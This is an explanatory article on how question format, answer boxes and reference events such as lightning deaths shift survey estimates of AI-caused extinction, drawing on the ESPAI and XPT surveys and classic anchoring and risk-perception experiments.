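# How question wording and reference events change expert estimates of catastrophic AI risk

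## What does a survey measure when it asks for the chance of an AI catastrophe?

For more than a decade, researchers have asked experts to estimate the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, usually meaning human extinction or something close to it. Getting people to state their uncertainty as numbers in a structured way is called elicitation. The experts' answers range from almost zero to almost 100%. Part of that spread reflects disagreement about where AI is heading, but part may come from how the question is asked. People who fill in a percentage can give a very different number from similar people who fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance", and a passing mention of lightning or nuclear war may pull an answer towards the risk of that event. A format effect is a difference in answers that comes from how a question is asked rather than from its content.

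Most of the evidence on AI comes from three projects. The oldest is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace, co-founder of the research organisation AI Impacts, has led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results were not yet available when she explained the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 researchers took part in the 2023 survey, about 15% of those contacted.

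The Forecasting Research Institute, which develops forecasting methods and builds on the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) once, from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either specialists in a particular risk or superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy in earlier tournaments. They spent four months trading arguments and revising their forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group had persuaded the other much by the end.

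Since June 2025 the same institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same panel new questions in repeated waves. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has more than 330 computer scientists, AI industry staff, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters, some from the top two percent of an earlier tournament. Members of the public answer many of the same questions.

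### A probability for something that has never happened

An insurer can make a decent estimate of a driver's chance of crashing this year by taking thousands of similar drivers and finding the fraction who crashed last year. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe this way, because AI has never killed a tenth of humanity and extinction could happen only once.

The number a respondent writes down is a degree of belief, which is usually explained in terms of a bet. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who believes the event has a 5% chance should think $5 is a fair price for the ticket. For extinction, the bet can only be hypothetical, because nobody would be left to collect. The rules of probability put some limits on these beliefs. For example, the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 can't be higher than the chance of the same catastrophe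 by 2100. But the rules don't determine a right answer, so one person can say 0.01% and another 50%, and both can be consistent.

We can also check a weather forecaster's probabilities by seeing whether it rained on about 30% of the days they gave a 30% chance of rain. This requires many forecasts with known outcomes. A person who gives AI extinction a 5% chance by 2100 makes only one forecast, and humanity's survival to 2100 wouldn't show that the forecast was wrong, since the same person gave survival a 95% chance.

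So far, the accuracy of these estimates can be checked only indirectly. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored XPT participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well. In 2022, however, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' was 3%. Their similar short-range accuracy gives no reason to prefer either number, and how well it predicts long-range accuracy is an open question. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in their ability to predict rare or unprecedented events.

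Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, put the risk at 10% to 20% in August 2026, but said in the same interview that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Scribner (2026), *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Grace answers this kind of objection in the AI Impacts FAQ. She argues that policy rests on guesses about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever has to decide. She adds that the survey disproves an older claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. This second argument works as long as many researchers give a chance too large to ignore, but anyone who wants to weigh the risk against what it would take to prevent it needs the estimates to be accurate.

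A degree of belief also has to be about something in particular, and the numbers in public debate often refer to different things. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher gave a chance of over 10% that AI would kill all humans within the next decade, as McGreevy (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said roughly 50% for extinction, with no time limit stated. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates don't show which of the three is most worried, because a person could hold the first two views at once, and the third doesn't cover a world with regulation. People also use the word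 "doom" differently. Scribner notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society.

A survey removes some of this confusion by asking everyone about the same event, with the same deadline and conditions. But its wording and answer format introduce other problems.

### One belief, several notations

A survey respondent can express the same belief as a probability of 0.1%, a 1-in-1,000 chance, or odds of 1 to 999. Those odds mean that the event happens in one case for every 999 in which it doesn't.

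| Percentage | 1 in X | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 |
| 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 to 19 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 to 999,999 |

Each row expresses the same probability in different ways, but the format might matter a lot to a person answering a survey. On a scale from 0 to 100%, the bottom two rows are almost indistinguishable because they are only about a tenth of a percentage point apart. Writing them as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 makes the thousandfold difference easy to see.

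Those two rows differ by three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000. The XPT medians of 0.38% and 3% (about 1 in 263 and 1 in 33) differ by a factor of eight, slightly less than one order of magnitude. Ratios like these matter more than percentage points for deciding how much to spend on prevention. If a catastrophe would be equally bad either way, cutting its risk from 1% to zero is worth a thousand times as much as cutting it from 0.001% to zero, even though people would call both risks "very unlikely" in conversation.

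Experts do sometimes give small probabilities. In LEAP's ninth wave, from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The institute reports in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* that the median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, assuming slow AI progress, and 10% by 2100, assuming rapid progress. The second figure is 125 times the first, but the two have different deadlines and assumptions, so the gap isn't a format effect.

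### Median and mean

Survey researchers rarely publish every answer. They summarize thousands of answers in one figure, and their choice of statistic can affect that figure as much as respondents' beliefs do. For example, five hypothetical answers of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60% have a median of 5% but a mean of about 15%.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, here 5%. The mean is the sum divided by the number of answers, here 76.1 divided by 5, or about 15.2%. Nobody in the group gave an answer near 15%. The one respondent who said 60% raised the mean to about three times the median. If that person had said 90%, the mean would have been about 21% and the median would still have been 5%.

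If the least worried person says one in a million instead of 0.1%, a drop of three orders of magnitude, the median doesn't move and the mean only falls from 15.22% to 15.20%. Both summaries are almost unaffected by how small the small answers are. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace notes that many answers of 0% or 1% in the real data might stand for tiny fractions of a percent, and that this would make almost no difference to the published results.

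ESPAI's 2023 answers have the same lopsided shape as the invented ones, and people who cite the survey summarize it so differently that a reader could think the figures came from separate surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard event, uses a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment as its benchmark. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which calls expert estimates important inputs for policy decisions, cites a mean of 14.4% within 100 years. The median for that question was also 5%, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) show in the preprint of the ESPAI paper. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for a worldwide halt to the race to build superintelligence, reports that 38% of respondents gave at least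 a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The median of those answers was again 5%.

A proposal to stop a whole branch of technology relies on the survey as evidence of how researchers in the field see the danger, so it matters whether they would have given similar answers to a slightly different question.

### Testing the question itself

Researchers use split-sample tests to find out whether the way a question is asked changes the answers. They write two or more versions of the question and randomly assign one to each respondent. The groups should then be alike in everything else, including expertise, pessimism and fondness for round numbers. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from the version they were given.

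In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 AI researchers, half answer version A of a question and give a median of 5%, while the other half answer version B and give a median of 1%. If all 1,000 had answered version A, the survey would have reported 5%, and nothing in the replies would have indicated that version B produces 1%. Surveying 100,000 researchers with version A would have given a very precise estimate of the answer to that version, but it still wouldn't have revealed the format effect.

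Comparing separate surveys is a poor way to measure the effect of wording. The Harvard study adapted its question from ESPAI, and the audience's mean before the event was 50.5%, against 16.2% among the AI researchers. We can't tell how much of that gap is due to wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists these differences: the audience had chosen to come, it was a different population, the question had an extra word ("unimpeded") in brackets, people ticked ranges instead of typing numbers, and more than two years of AI progress lay between the two surveys. Any of these could account for part of the gap.

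ESPAI uses split samples. For every question about when AI will reach a milestone, a random half of the respondents give probabilities for a list of years, and the other half give years for a list of probabilities. Each person keeps the same format throughout, to avoid confusion. The survey also randomly assigns respondents one of three versions of the question about human extinction. In 2023, half of the people who answered a question about the priority of AI safety research saw one additional example of such research, on bias in AI systems. Grace and colleagues found that the example made no difference to the answers and pooled the two halves.

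A split sample can show that two versions of a question get different answers, but not which answer is better. The difference is a format effect only if both versions ask about the same thing, which is debatable for events described as loosely as "severe disempowerment."

### Anchoring, availability and framing

Anchoring is the psychologists' term for the way people's estimates are pulled towards a number or event they saw just before answering. Someone who has just read that 1 person in 300,000 dies by lightning may start from that figure when estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe and adjust too little. A higher figure, such as 10%, can pull the estimate upwards.

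Availability is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. It could raise or lower estimates of AI catastrophe, because films and news stories supply plenty of vivid examples but history supplies none. In ESPAI, respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than those who had thought less. Availability would fit that result, but so would the simpler explanation that people who worry about AI spend more time thinking about it.

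Framing, in the strict sense, means presenting the same facts as gains or as losses. A doctor can tell patients that 90 out of 100 people survive an operation or that 10 out of 100 die from it, and the second version may well deter more of them. People who run AI surveys use the word much more loosely. Grace and colleagues cite the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on framing, but apply the term to the choice between asking for years and asking for probabilities, which involves no gains or losses. In an AI survey, "framing effect" therefore usually means any effect of a question's format.

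Using the term "anchoring" loosely can hide why estimates differ. The XPT's organisers asked college graduates the question about AI in two ways, and the answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. The version that produced the low numbers had both a list of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and a 1-in-X answer box. Either could have caused the difference, but only the list would be an anchor.

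## How do familiar events and numbers pull judgements of unfamiliar risks?

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people let a number about one thing affect their judgement of another. A mention of lightning can lower an estimate of AI risk only if this happens. Most of the experiments use questions with known answers, such as how many Americans die of diabetes each year, so researchers can measure how wrong people's estimates are as well as how far they shift.

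### A number from a wheel of fortune

In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% among people who got a 10 and 45% among people who got a 65, even though a number from a wheel had no bearing on the question. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

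People can also supply the anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 in the group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × ... × 1, and 512 in the group that saw 1 × 2 × 3 × ... × 8. The right answer is 40,320. Their explanation is that people multiply the first few numbers, stop, and adjust too little from that partial result. So a questionnaire can produce anchoring without printing any number, for example if respondents start from their own answer to the previous question.

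Anchoring has held up well in replications by other researchers. In 2014, the Many Labs project tested four anchoring questions on 36 separate samples, more than 6,000 people in all, and found large effects on all four.

The reference events in a risk survey give respondents real information, unlike the wheel's number. Lightning, for example, kills people at a known rate, and knowing that rate could help someone who is new to small probabilities. The best-known study of how people judge death tolls also used true numbers as anchors.

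### Deaths from cars and deaths from electrocution

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, recruited 74 people through the University of Oregon's campus newspaper and gave them an alphabetical list of 41 causes of death. Forty participants read that motor accidents killed 50,000 people a year in the United States, while the other 34 read that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were close to the truth. Everyone then estimated the yearly deaths from the other 40 causes and could change their answers until the whole list looked right.

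The researchers excluded three people whose estimates added up to more than 50 million deaths a year, and one whose estimates were all below 1,000. That left 39 people in the car group and 31 in the electrocution group. The researchers summarized each group's answers with the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the answers, so a single enormous answer has much less influence than it would on the ordinary mean.

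| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Car group's estimate | Electrocution group's estimate | Ratio of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning by vitamins | 1 | 237 | 44 | 5.4 |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 | 4.3 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 | 1.5 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 | 2.0 |
| Infectious hepatitis | 677 | 907 | 328 | 2.8 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 | 2.3 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 | 2.1 |
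| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 91,285 | 0.9 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 | 2.3 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 | 1.2 |

The car group generally gave higher estimates. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that it did so for 34 of the 41 causes, but their published table shows 35 of 39, excluding the two causes whose death tolls one group or the other already knew. Across those 39 causes, the car group's estimate was typically about 2.1 times the electrocution group's.

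The reported significance test on the count treats each cause as separate evidence, but the same 70 people judged all of them. A few people who give high numbers for everything could therefore raise a whole column. The direction of the result is consistent with other work on anchoring, but the exact factor is uncertain because the groups are so small.

The shift was much larger for rare causes than for common ones. The median ratio between the groups was about 4 for the eight causes that killed fewer than 20 Americans a year, and about 1.1 for the eight most common causes other than motor accidents. One possible reason is that people know something about how common cancer and heart disease are but almost nothing about botulism, so for botulism they rely on whatever number they have. If so, anchors should matter more for human extinction caused by AI, which nobody has experienced, than for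 heart disease.

### Rare causes, dramatic causes

People overestimated the rare causes of death and underestimated the common ones, whichever number they had read. The group that had read the number of car deaths estimated that botulism killed 379 people a year, when it killed about two, and that heart disease killed 25,900, when it killed 738,000. Lichtenstein and colleagues call this pattern the primary bias.

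The car group overestimated deaths from causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated deaths from those that killed more. With electrocution as the anchor, the switch came at about 250. Infectious hepatitis, with 677 deaths, falls between the two, so the car group guessed too high and the electrocution group too low. A researcher who had run only one version of the questionnaire could have concluded that the public exaggerates the danger of hepatitis, or that it underrates it, depending on the version.

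The flattening seems to come from what people know about causes of death, or how they use that knowledge, rather than from a reluctance to write very large or very small numbers. Lichtenstein and colleagues tested for that reluctance by asking other students to compare how often pairs of English words occur, such as "the" and "cork". Those students readily gave large ratios and didn't underestimate them.

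A secondary bias remained after allowing for the flattening. People gave relatively high numbers for accidents, floods, tornadoes, homicide and cancer, and relatively low ones for diabetes, asthma, tuberculosis and stroke. For example, both groups thought tornadoes killed at least five times as many people as lightning, when lightning killed slightly more. Both also put homicide above suicide, when suicide was about 30% more common. Lichtenstein and colleagues went through 184 days of the local newspaper and found reports of 278 deaths from homicide, 29 from suicide and none from diabetes.

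They concluded that people rely on how easily examples come to mind, which is the availability effect from the previous section. Not everyone accepts this. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks: Biased media, but unbiased minds*, re-examines the conclusion about dramatic causes. That dispute is about why tornadoes seem more deadly than asthma, so it doesn't affect the difference between the two groups, who judged the same list of causes and had seen the same kind of news coverage.

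In a later experiment, warning people about the bias didn't help. Thirty students read an explanation of how publicity and memorable examples distort judgements of this kind, and were asked not to let that happen. They then compared 31 pairs of causes, and did no better than 22 students who had read no warning. The warning didn't cover anchors, but the result is a reason to doubt that a sentence at the top of an AI survey asking people to ignore the reference events would achieve much.

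Lichtenstein and colleagues also repeat J. E. Selvidge's 1972 suggestion that people judge probabilities on a scale marked with familiar events. The XPT's organisers did something close to this when they listed unlikely events next to the question about AI. Lichtenstein and colleagues add the condition that people must already rank the marker events in the right order. Lightning does badly on this test, since only 37% of the 111 students in their first experiment knew that it kills more people than botulism, although it kills about 50 times as many. Among 77 members of the League of Women Voters, chosen as some of the best-informed citizens in town, 45% knew. Printing the true rate next to each event would correct the order, but respondents would then also see a number with every marker.

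All of these causes have official statistics. In 1978, Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimated rare events and gave too much weight to dramatic ones. They suspected that these biases might be even stronger for hazards without official statistics, such as recombinant DNA research and nuclear waste.

### How strong is the pull?

A shift by a factor of two is impressive if the anchors were close together and feeble if they were a million times apart. To compare experiments, we need to divide the shift in the estimates by the gap between the anchors. Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed an index of this kind in 1995, and Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, uses a version with logarithms to measure anchoring in AI systems. It works just as well for people:

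anchoring index = ln(estimate after high anchor ÷ estimate after low anchor) ÷ ln(high anchor ÷ low anchor)

The index is 0 if people ignore the anchor and 1 if their estimates move in full proportion to it, so that an anchor ten times as high produces an estimate ten times as high. The index uses logarithms so that it depends on ratios, which suits quantities that range from 2 to 738,000 deaths.

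In the lethal-events experiment, the anchors were 50,000 and 1,000, a ratio of 50, and the two groups' estimates typically differed by a factor of 2.1. Dividing ln(2.1), about 0.74, by ln(50), about 3.91, gives an index of 0.19. A factor of 2 would give 0.18, and a factor of 5 would give 0.41. By cause of death, the index is slightly below zero for all diseases together, 0.05 for heart disease, 0.37 for botulism and 0.43 for poisoning by vitamins. The wheel of fortune experiment gives 0.31, but the comparison is rough because its estimates were percentages, which can't go above 100.

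The index measures influence, which isn't always error. Someone who learns that 50,000 people die in cars each year has learned something true about the size of death tolls in America and should probably raise some of their other estimates, though the guess of 379 deaths from botulism is harder to defend.

We can use the index to check whether anchoring could explain the gap of nearly six orders of magnitude between college graduates' answers to the XPT's two versions of the AI question. If anchoring affected those answers as strongly as it did estimates for the rarest causes of death, with an index of about 0.4, the anchors would have to be about 15 orders of magnitude apart to move the answers by a factor of a million. No list of everyday risks covers close to that range. Either anchors affect estimates of AI catastrophe far more than estimates of botulism deaths, or most of the gap came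 from the 1-in-X answer box.

### One death rate, four questions

There is older evidence that an answer box can do this. Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983), in *Judged Lethality*, studied how likely people think it is that someone who has a disease or an accident will die of it. They asked about 20 conditions, and randomly varied nothing except the form of the question, which came in four versions. For influenza, the versions were roughly these:

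- Of every 100,000 people who have influenza, how many die of it?
- Last year 80 million people had influenza. How many of them died of it?
- For each person who dies of influenza, how many have it and survive?
- In a normal year 5,000 people die of influenza. How many have it and survive?

About 40 people answered each version. The four questions are equivalent, in the sense that simple arithmetic turns any of the answers into a death rate per 100,000 sufferers. If 20 people survive for each one who dies, for instance, the death rate is 100,000 divided by 21, or about 4,760. Here are the results for four of the conditions, all converted in this way:

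| Condition | Deaths per 100,000 | Number of deaths | Survivors per death | Number of survivors | Official statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 393 | 6 | 26 | 511 | 6 |
| Diabetes | 487 | 101 | 52 | 5,666 | 800 |
| Car accidents | 6,195 | 3,272 | 31 | 6,813 | 2,500 |
| Heart attacks | 13,011 | 3,666 | 131 | 27,477 | 16,250 |

The four groups' highest and lowest rates for car accidents differed by a factor of about 220. For diabetes, one group's answers were seven times too high and another's were 15 times too low. Yet the groups largely agreed on which conditions were deadlier. The rank correlations between them ranged from 0.72 to 0.83, where 1 would be an identical order, and each group's order was also close to the one in the official statistics. Fischhoff and MacGregor concluded that people have stable beliefs about which conditions are more lethal, but that the absolute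 numbers vary enormously with the question.

The question about survivors per death is the most interesting for AI surveys because its answer, odds of 1 to X, is almost the same as the X in "a 1-in-X chance". It produced the lowest death rates by a wide margin. For heart attacks, people's answers imply about 760 survivors for each death, when the real number was five. The group who estimated heart attack deaths per 100,000 came very close to the truth. The two formats therefore gave answers about 100 times apart for the same quantity, even though neither included a list of reference events.

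People given the survivors-per-death question also agreed with each other much less than people in the other groups did, and five of the 40 wrote percentages by mistake. When Fischhoff and MacGregor asked which wording felt most natural, people preferred the two questions about deaths. In a second experiment, new participants made their estimates, saw the correct answers, and were asked without warning to recall those answers about an hour later. The survivors-per-death group's typical error fell from a factor of about 10 to less than 3, about the same as everyone else's, so their difficulty seems to have been in turning a vague sense of danger into that kind of number.

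Fischhoff and MacGregor couldn't explain all the differences with a single cause. If people were simply reluctant to write large numbers, they would have given too few survivors in both survivor questions, but in one of them they gave far too many. If thinking about deaths made death seem more likely, both death questions should have produced higher rates than both survivor questions, but they didn't. Anchoring didn't provide an explanation either, because each form contained several numbers, including the population of the United States and its total deaths. Nobody could tell which number people had started from, so an analyst could always pick one afterwards that fitted the result.

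### Three explanations of anchoring

Psychologists still disagree about why anchors work. In the oldest explanation, from Tversky and Kahneman, people start at the anchor, move towards what they believe, and stop too soon. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) describes the usual account, in which people have a range of values they find plausible and someone who starts from a low anchor stops at the bottom of that range. The paper adds that people also stop early because, when uncertain, they avoid answers that feel extreme.

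The insufficient adjustment explanation implies that people's estimates move in one direction, away from the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* looked for that movement and found no evidence of it. It also reports that anchoring disappeared in two studies where participants used a visual scale or chose between two options instead of typing a number. The paper recommends dropping the current version of the theory but still regards some form of adjustment as the most promising idea for future work.

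A second explanation is selective recall. When people consider whether the true value is higher or lower than the anchor, they think of facts that fit the anchor, and those facts are still in mind when they make their own estimate. Someone who has just compared AI with nuclear war may think of weapons, accidents and international rivalry, while someone who has compared it with lightning may think of freak events that happen to other people. This theory predicts that the anchor should have no effect if making the estimate would bring the same facts to mind anyway, and Bahník and Strack (2016) found this in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*. Their result is good evidence that recall plays a part, although it is hard to see which facts a number from a wheel would bring to mind.

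Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed a third explanation, scale distortion, in 2012. On their account, the anchor changes how people use the numbers but not their impression of the thing they are judging. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* gives the example of a giraffe. A thousand pounds may seem a reasonable weight for one, but it sounds like a lot to someone who has just been thinking about 15 pounds, so that person writes a smaller number while picturing the same giraffe. In support, Frederick and Mochon showed that guessing a wolf's weight in pounds affects a later guess of a giraffe's weight in pounds, but not related judgements on a different scale. Those judgements should also have changed if the wolf had made people imagine a smaller giraffe.

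*Anchoring without scale distortion* reports evidence against this theory. Participants considered an anchor, answered twelve questions about other values on the same scale, and then estimated the quantity the anchor had been about. The original anchor still influenced their estimates, and the most recent number made little difference. If anchors worked by changing how large a number feels, the twelve questions should have removed the anchor's effect, and the most recent number should have had the most influence.

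The three explanations are compatible, and the evidence doesn't favour any one of them in every case. Scale distortion can't fully explain anchoring, but it might explain much of the effect when the anchor comes immediately before the answer, as it does when a survey prints a list of reference events above the answer box.

### When the number moves and the belief doesn't

Scale distortion matters most for surveys because it can lead two people with the same view to report different numbers. The other two explanations at least involve a judgement about the event. For example, a person who recalls different facts after reading about nuclear war temporarily has a different view of AI.

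Two researchers who are equally worried about AI could give very different probabilities of a catastrophe. One might read that lightning kills 1 person in 300,000, feel that 3% would be absurdly large by comparison, and write 0.1%, while the other sees no such comparison and writes 3%. They would give the same answer if asked whether AI is a bigger threat than a pandemic, or how much of a research budget should go to safety. But anyone who used their numbers in a cost-benefit calculation would conclude that one values prevention 30 times as much as the other. The same thing can happen with words. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013) describes two cancer specialists who took "improbable" to mean 5% or less on a scale whose designers had put the word at around 15%.

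The theories make different predictions about what else should change. If a reference event changes only how people use the scale, it should also shift their answers about unrelated events on that scale, but not their rankings or their choices between two options. If it changes what people think about AI, the rankings and choices should change too. Researchers can't distinguish these effects if a survey collects only one probability from each person.

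In the lethal-events experiment, the anchor raised or lowered most of the estimated death rates but barely changed the order of the causes. The correlation between the two groups' estimates, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.98. Fischhoff and MacGregor's four groups also kept roughly the same order, though their numbers differed by factors of up to about 220. This pattern would appear if people had firm beliefs about relative danger but only a vague sense of the numbers. It would also appear if people started from a common anchor and adjusted too little each time, so these results don't settle which explanation is right.

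Fischhoff and MacGregor considered two possibilities. People may have one underlying belief about how deadly a disease is and make mistakes when they translate it into an unfamiliar form, in which case a better question could recover the belief. Or they may have several loosely connected beliefs, such as one about death rates and another about survivors, that rank diseases in the same order but differ on how deadly they are. Each question format would then draw out something the person really thinks, and there would be no single number to find. Fischhoff and MacGregor doubted that any experiment could decide between the two for knowledge that people pick up in everyday life, even about diseases with good statistics.

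## Do people who answer 5% mean something much smaller?

The median expert in the XPT gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of the world's people within five years, the median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 9%. These are the main estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and respondents gave all of them as percentages.

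The organisers also put similar questions to 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The graduates' median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, recalls wondering whether they could have skipped the forecasters and just asked random people on the internet.

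Then the organisers asked the graduates again, in a different way.

### From 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million

The follow-up survey gave ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The graduates then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

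| Median chance by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Graduates, percentage format | Graduates, follow-up | Ratio of graduates' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The fall from 5% (1 in 20) to 1 in 15 million is a factor of 750,000, and the fall from 2% (1 in 50) to 1 in 30 million is a factor of 600,000. Both are just short of six orders of magnitude.

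The difference between a 2% and a 1-in-30-million chance of extinction would change the result of almost any cost-benefit calculation. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the expected loss is 160 million lives at 2% and about 270 at 1 in 30 million.

AI's median was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second, so the graduates seem to have kept roughly the same view of how AI compares with everything else that might wipe out humanity. Similarly, people who judged the lethality of diseases in Fischhoff and MacGregor's experiment largely agreed on how the diseases ranked but gave very different numbers.

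The medians don't show how many graduates changed their answers. If nearly half of them gave a tiny chance the first time, a few more doing so the second time could have moved the median by several orders of magnitude. It's unclear whether beliefs changed or only the numbers people gave, although Karger says the public "changed their beliefs a lot".

### What the follow-up can't separate

The graduates saw a new answer format and a list of mostly unfamiliar probabilities, and they were answering for the second time. Any of these could have lowered their estimates.

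A box for percentages brings to mind numbers between 0 and 100, while a blank after "1 in" brings to mind numbers like a thousand or a million. Someone who thinks AI can't cause extinction can type 0% in the box, but has to fill the blank with some very large number because no "1 in" answer equals zero.

The list of examples could have anchored people's answers, or it could have taught them how much small probabilities differ. Karger's reason for including it was that people who state a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. Repeating the question may also have affected answers on its own. Someone who has said 5% and then sees the same question under a list of very rare events could reasonably take it as a hint that 5% was too high.

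In later work with the public, the institute removed the rarest examples from its list, and Karger reports that several respondents chose the lowest number still on it. Karger says they may have been badly calibrated or just trying to say that the risk is very low.

These respondents were choosing their answers from the list. The anchoring studies suggested that the list's effect was far too small to explain the fall in estimates, but someone who always picks the lowest number listed will lower their answer by as much as that number drops. If enough people did that, the list could explain much more of the fall. It is unclear whether "several" respondents are enough.

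### Four groups instead of two surveys

Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about the cause. One thought the list of rare events was the more likely cause, and offered a small bet on the outcome of any follow-up study. Another expected the effect to persist with hardly any examples, because people mostly see odds used for lotteries and other long shots, and percentages used for things like elections, where the chances lie between 5% and 95%.

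One of them sketched an experiment that would settle it. One group would see the rare events written as percentages: 50% for the coin, 0.0003% for lightning, 0.00001% for the newborn president. Another would see the 1-in-X format with only common events, such as rolling a five on a die (1 in 6), two people out of ten sharing a birthday (1 in 9) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). Together with the two versions the organisers had already used, this makes a two-by-two design:

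| | No rare examples | Rare examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage format | 2% in the first survey | Missing from the XPT |
| 1-in-X format | Missing from the XPT | 1 in 30 million in the follow-up |

Researchers would assign people to the four groups at random and ask each person only once, which avoids the problem of asking people twice. Ideally, the group that answers in percentages without seeing rare examples would also see the common events, since any list may change how people answer.

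Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two missing groups had answered 0.02% when given percentages with rare examples, and 1 in 5,000 when given the 1-in-X format with common examples. Each change alone would have lowered the first survey's 2% by a factor of 100. If the two effects multiplied, the group that got both changes would answer 1 in 500,000. The follow-up's 1 in 30 million is another 60 times lower, so the rest of the drop would have to come from the two changes reinforcing each other or from asking the same people twice.

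The experiment wouldn't need a large sample. With 912 people, each of the four groups would have 228. Even if the answers within a group had a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, the median would be uncertain by only about a quarter of an order of magnitude. That is small compared with a gap of nearly six orders of magnitude.

The closest published experiments are about ordinary hazards. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) reports three studies in which people estimated the chances of unlikely hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The choice of scale strongly affected the estimates. Some people were also shown a set of comparison risks or a *risk ladder*, a list that ranks familiar risks by probability to help people place a new one. Neither reduced the effect of the scale.

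The comparison risks themselves also tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, and they changed estimates for more common hazards less. So the format and the examples could both have affected answers in the XPT follow-up, since the format can change answers even when everyone sees the same examples, and examples can lower estimates for rare events. But these studies used "x in 100,000" rather than percentages, and hazards with known statistics rather than AI extinction, so they can't show how much of the 600,000-fold difference came from the format and how much from the examples.

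There is also a reason to expect the 1-in-X format to produce lower numbers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a guide to presenting numbers to the public, notes that people generally find a "5%" chance less risky than "1 in 20". Someone who has a vague sense of how dangerous AI is, and picks a number that sounds about right, would then need a smaller probability in the 1-in-X format to express the same level of worry. This would explain why estimates in that format are lower, but it's hard to believe that it explains how much lower they are.

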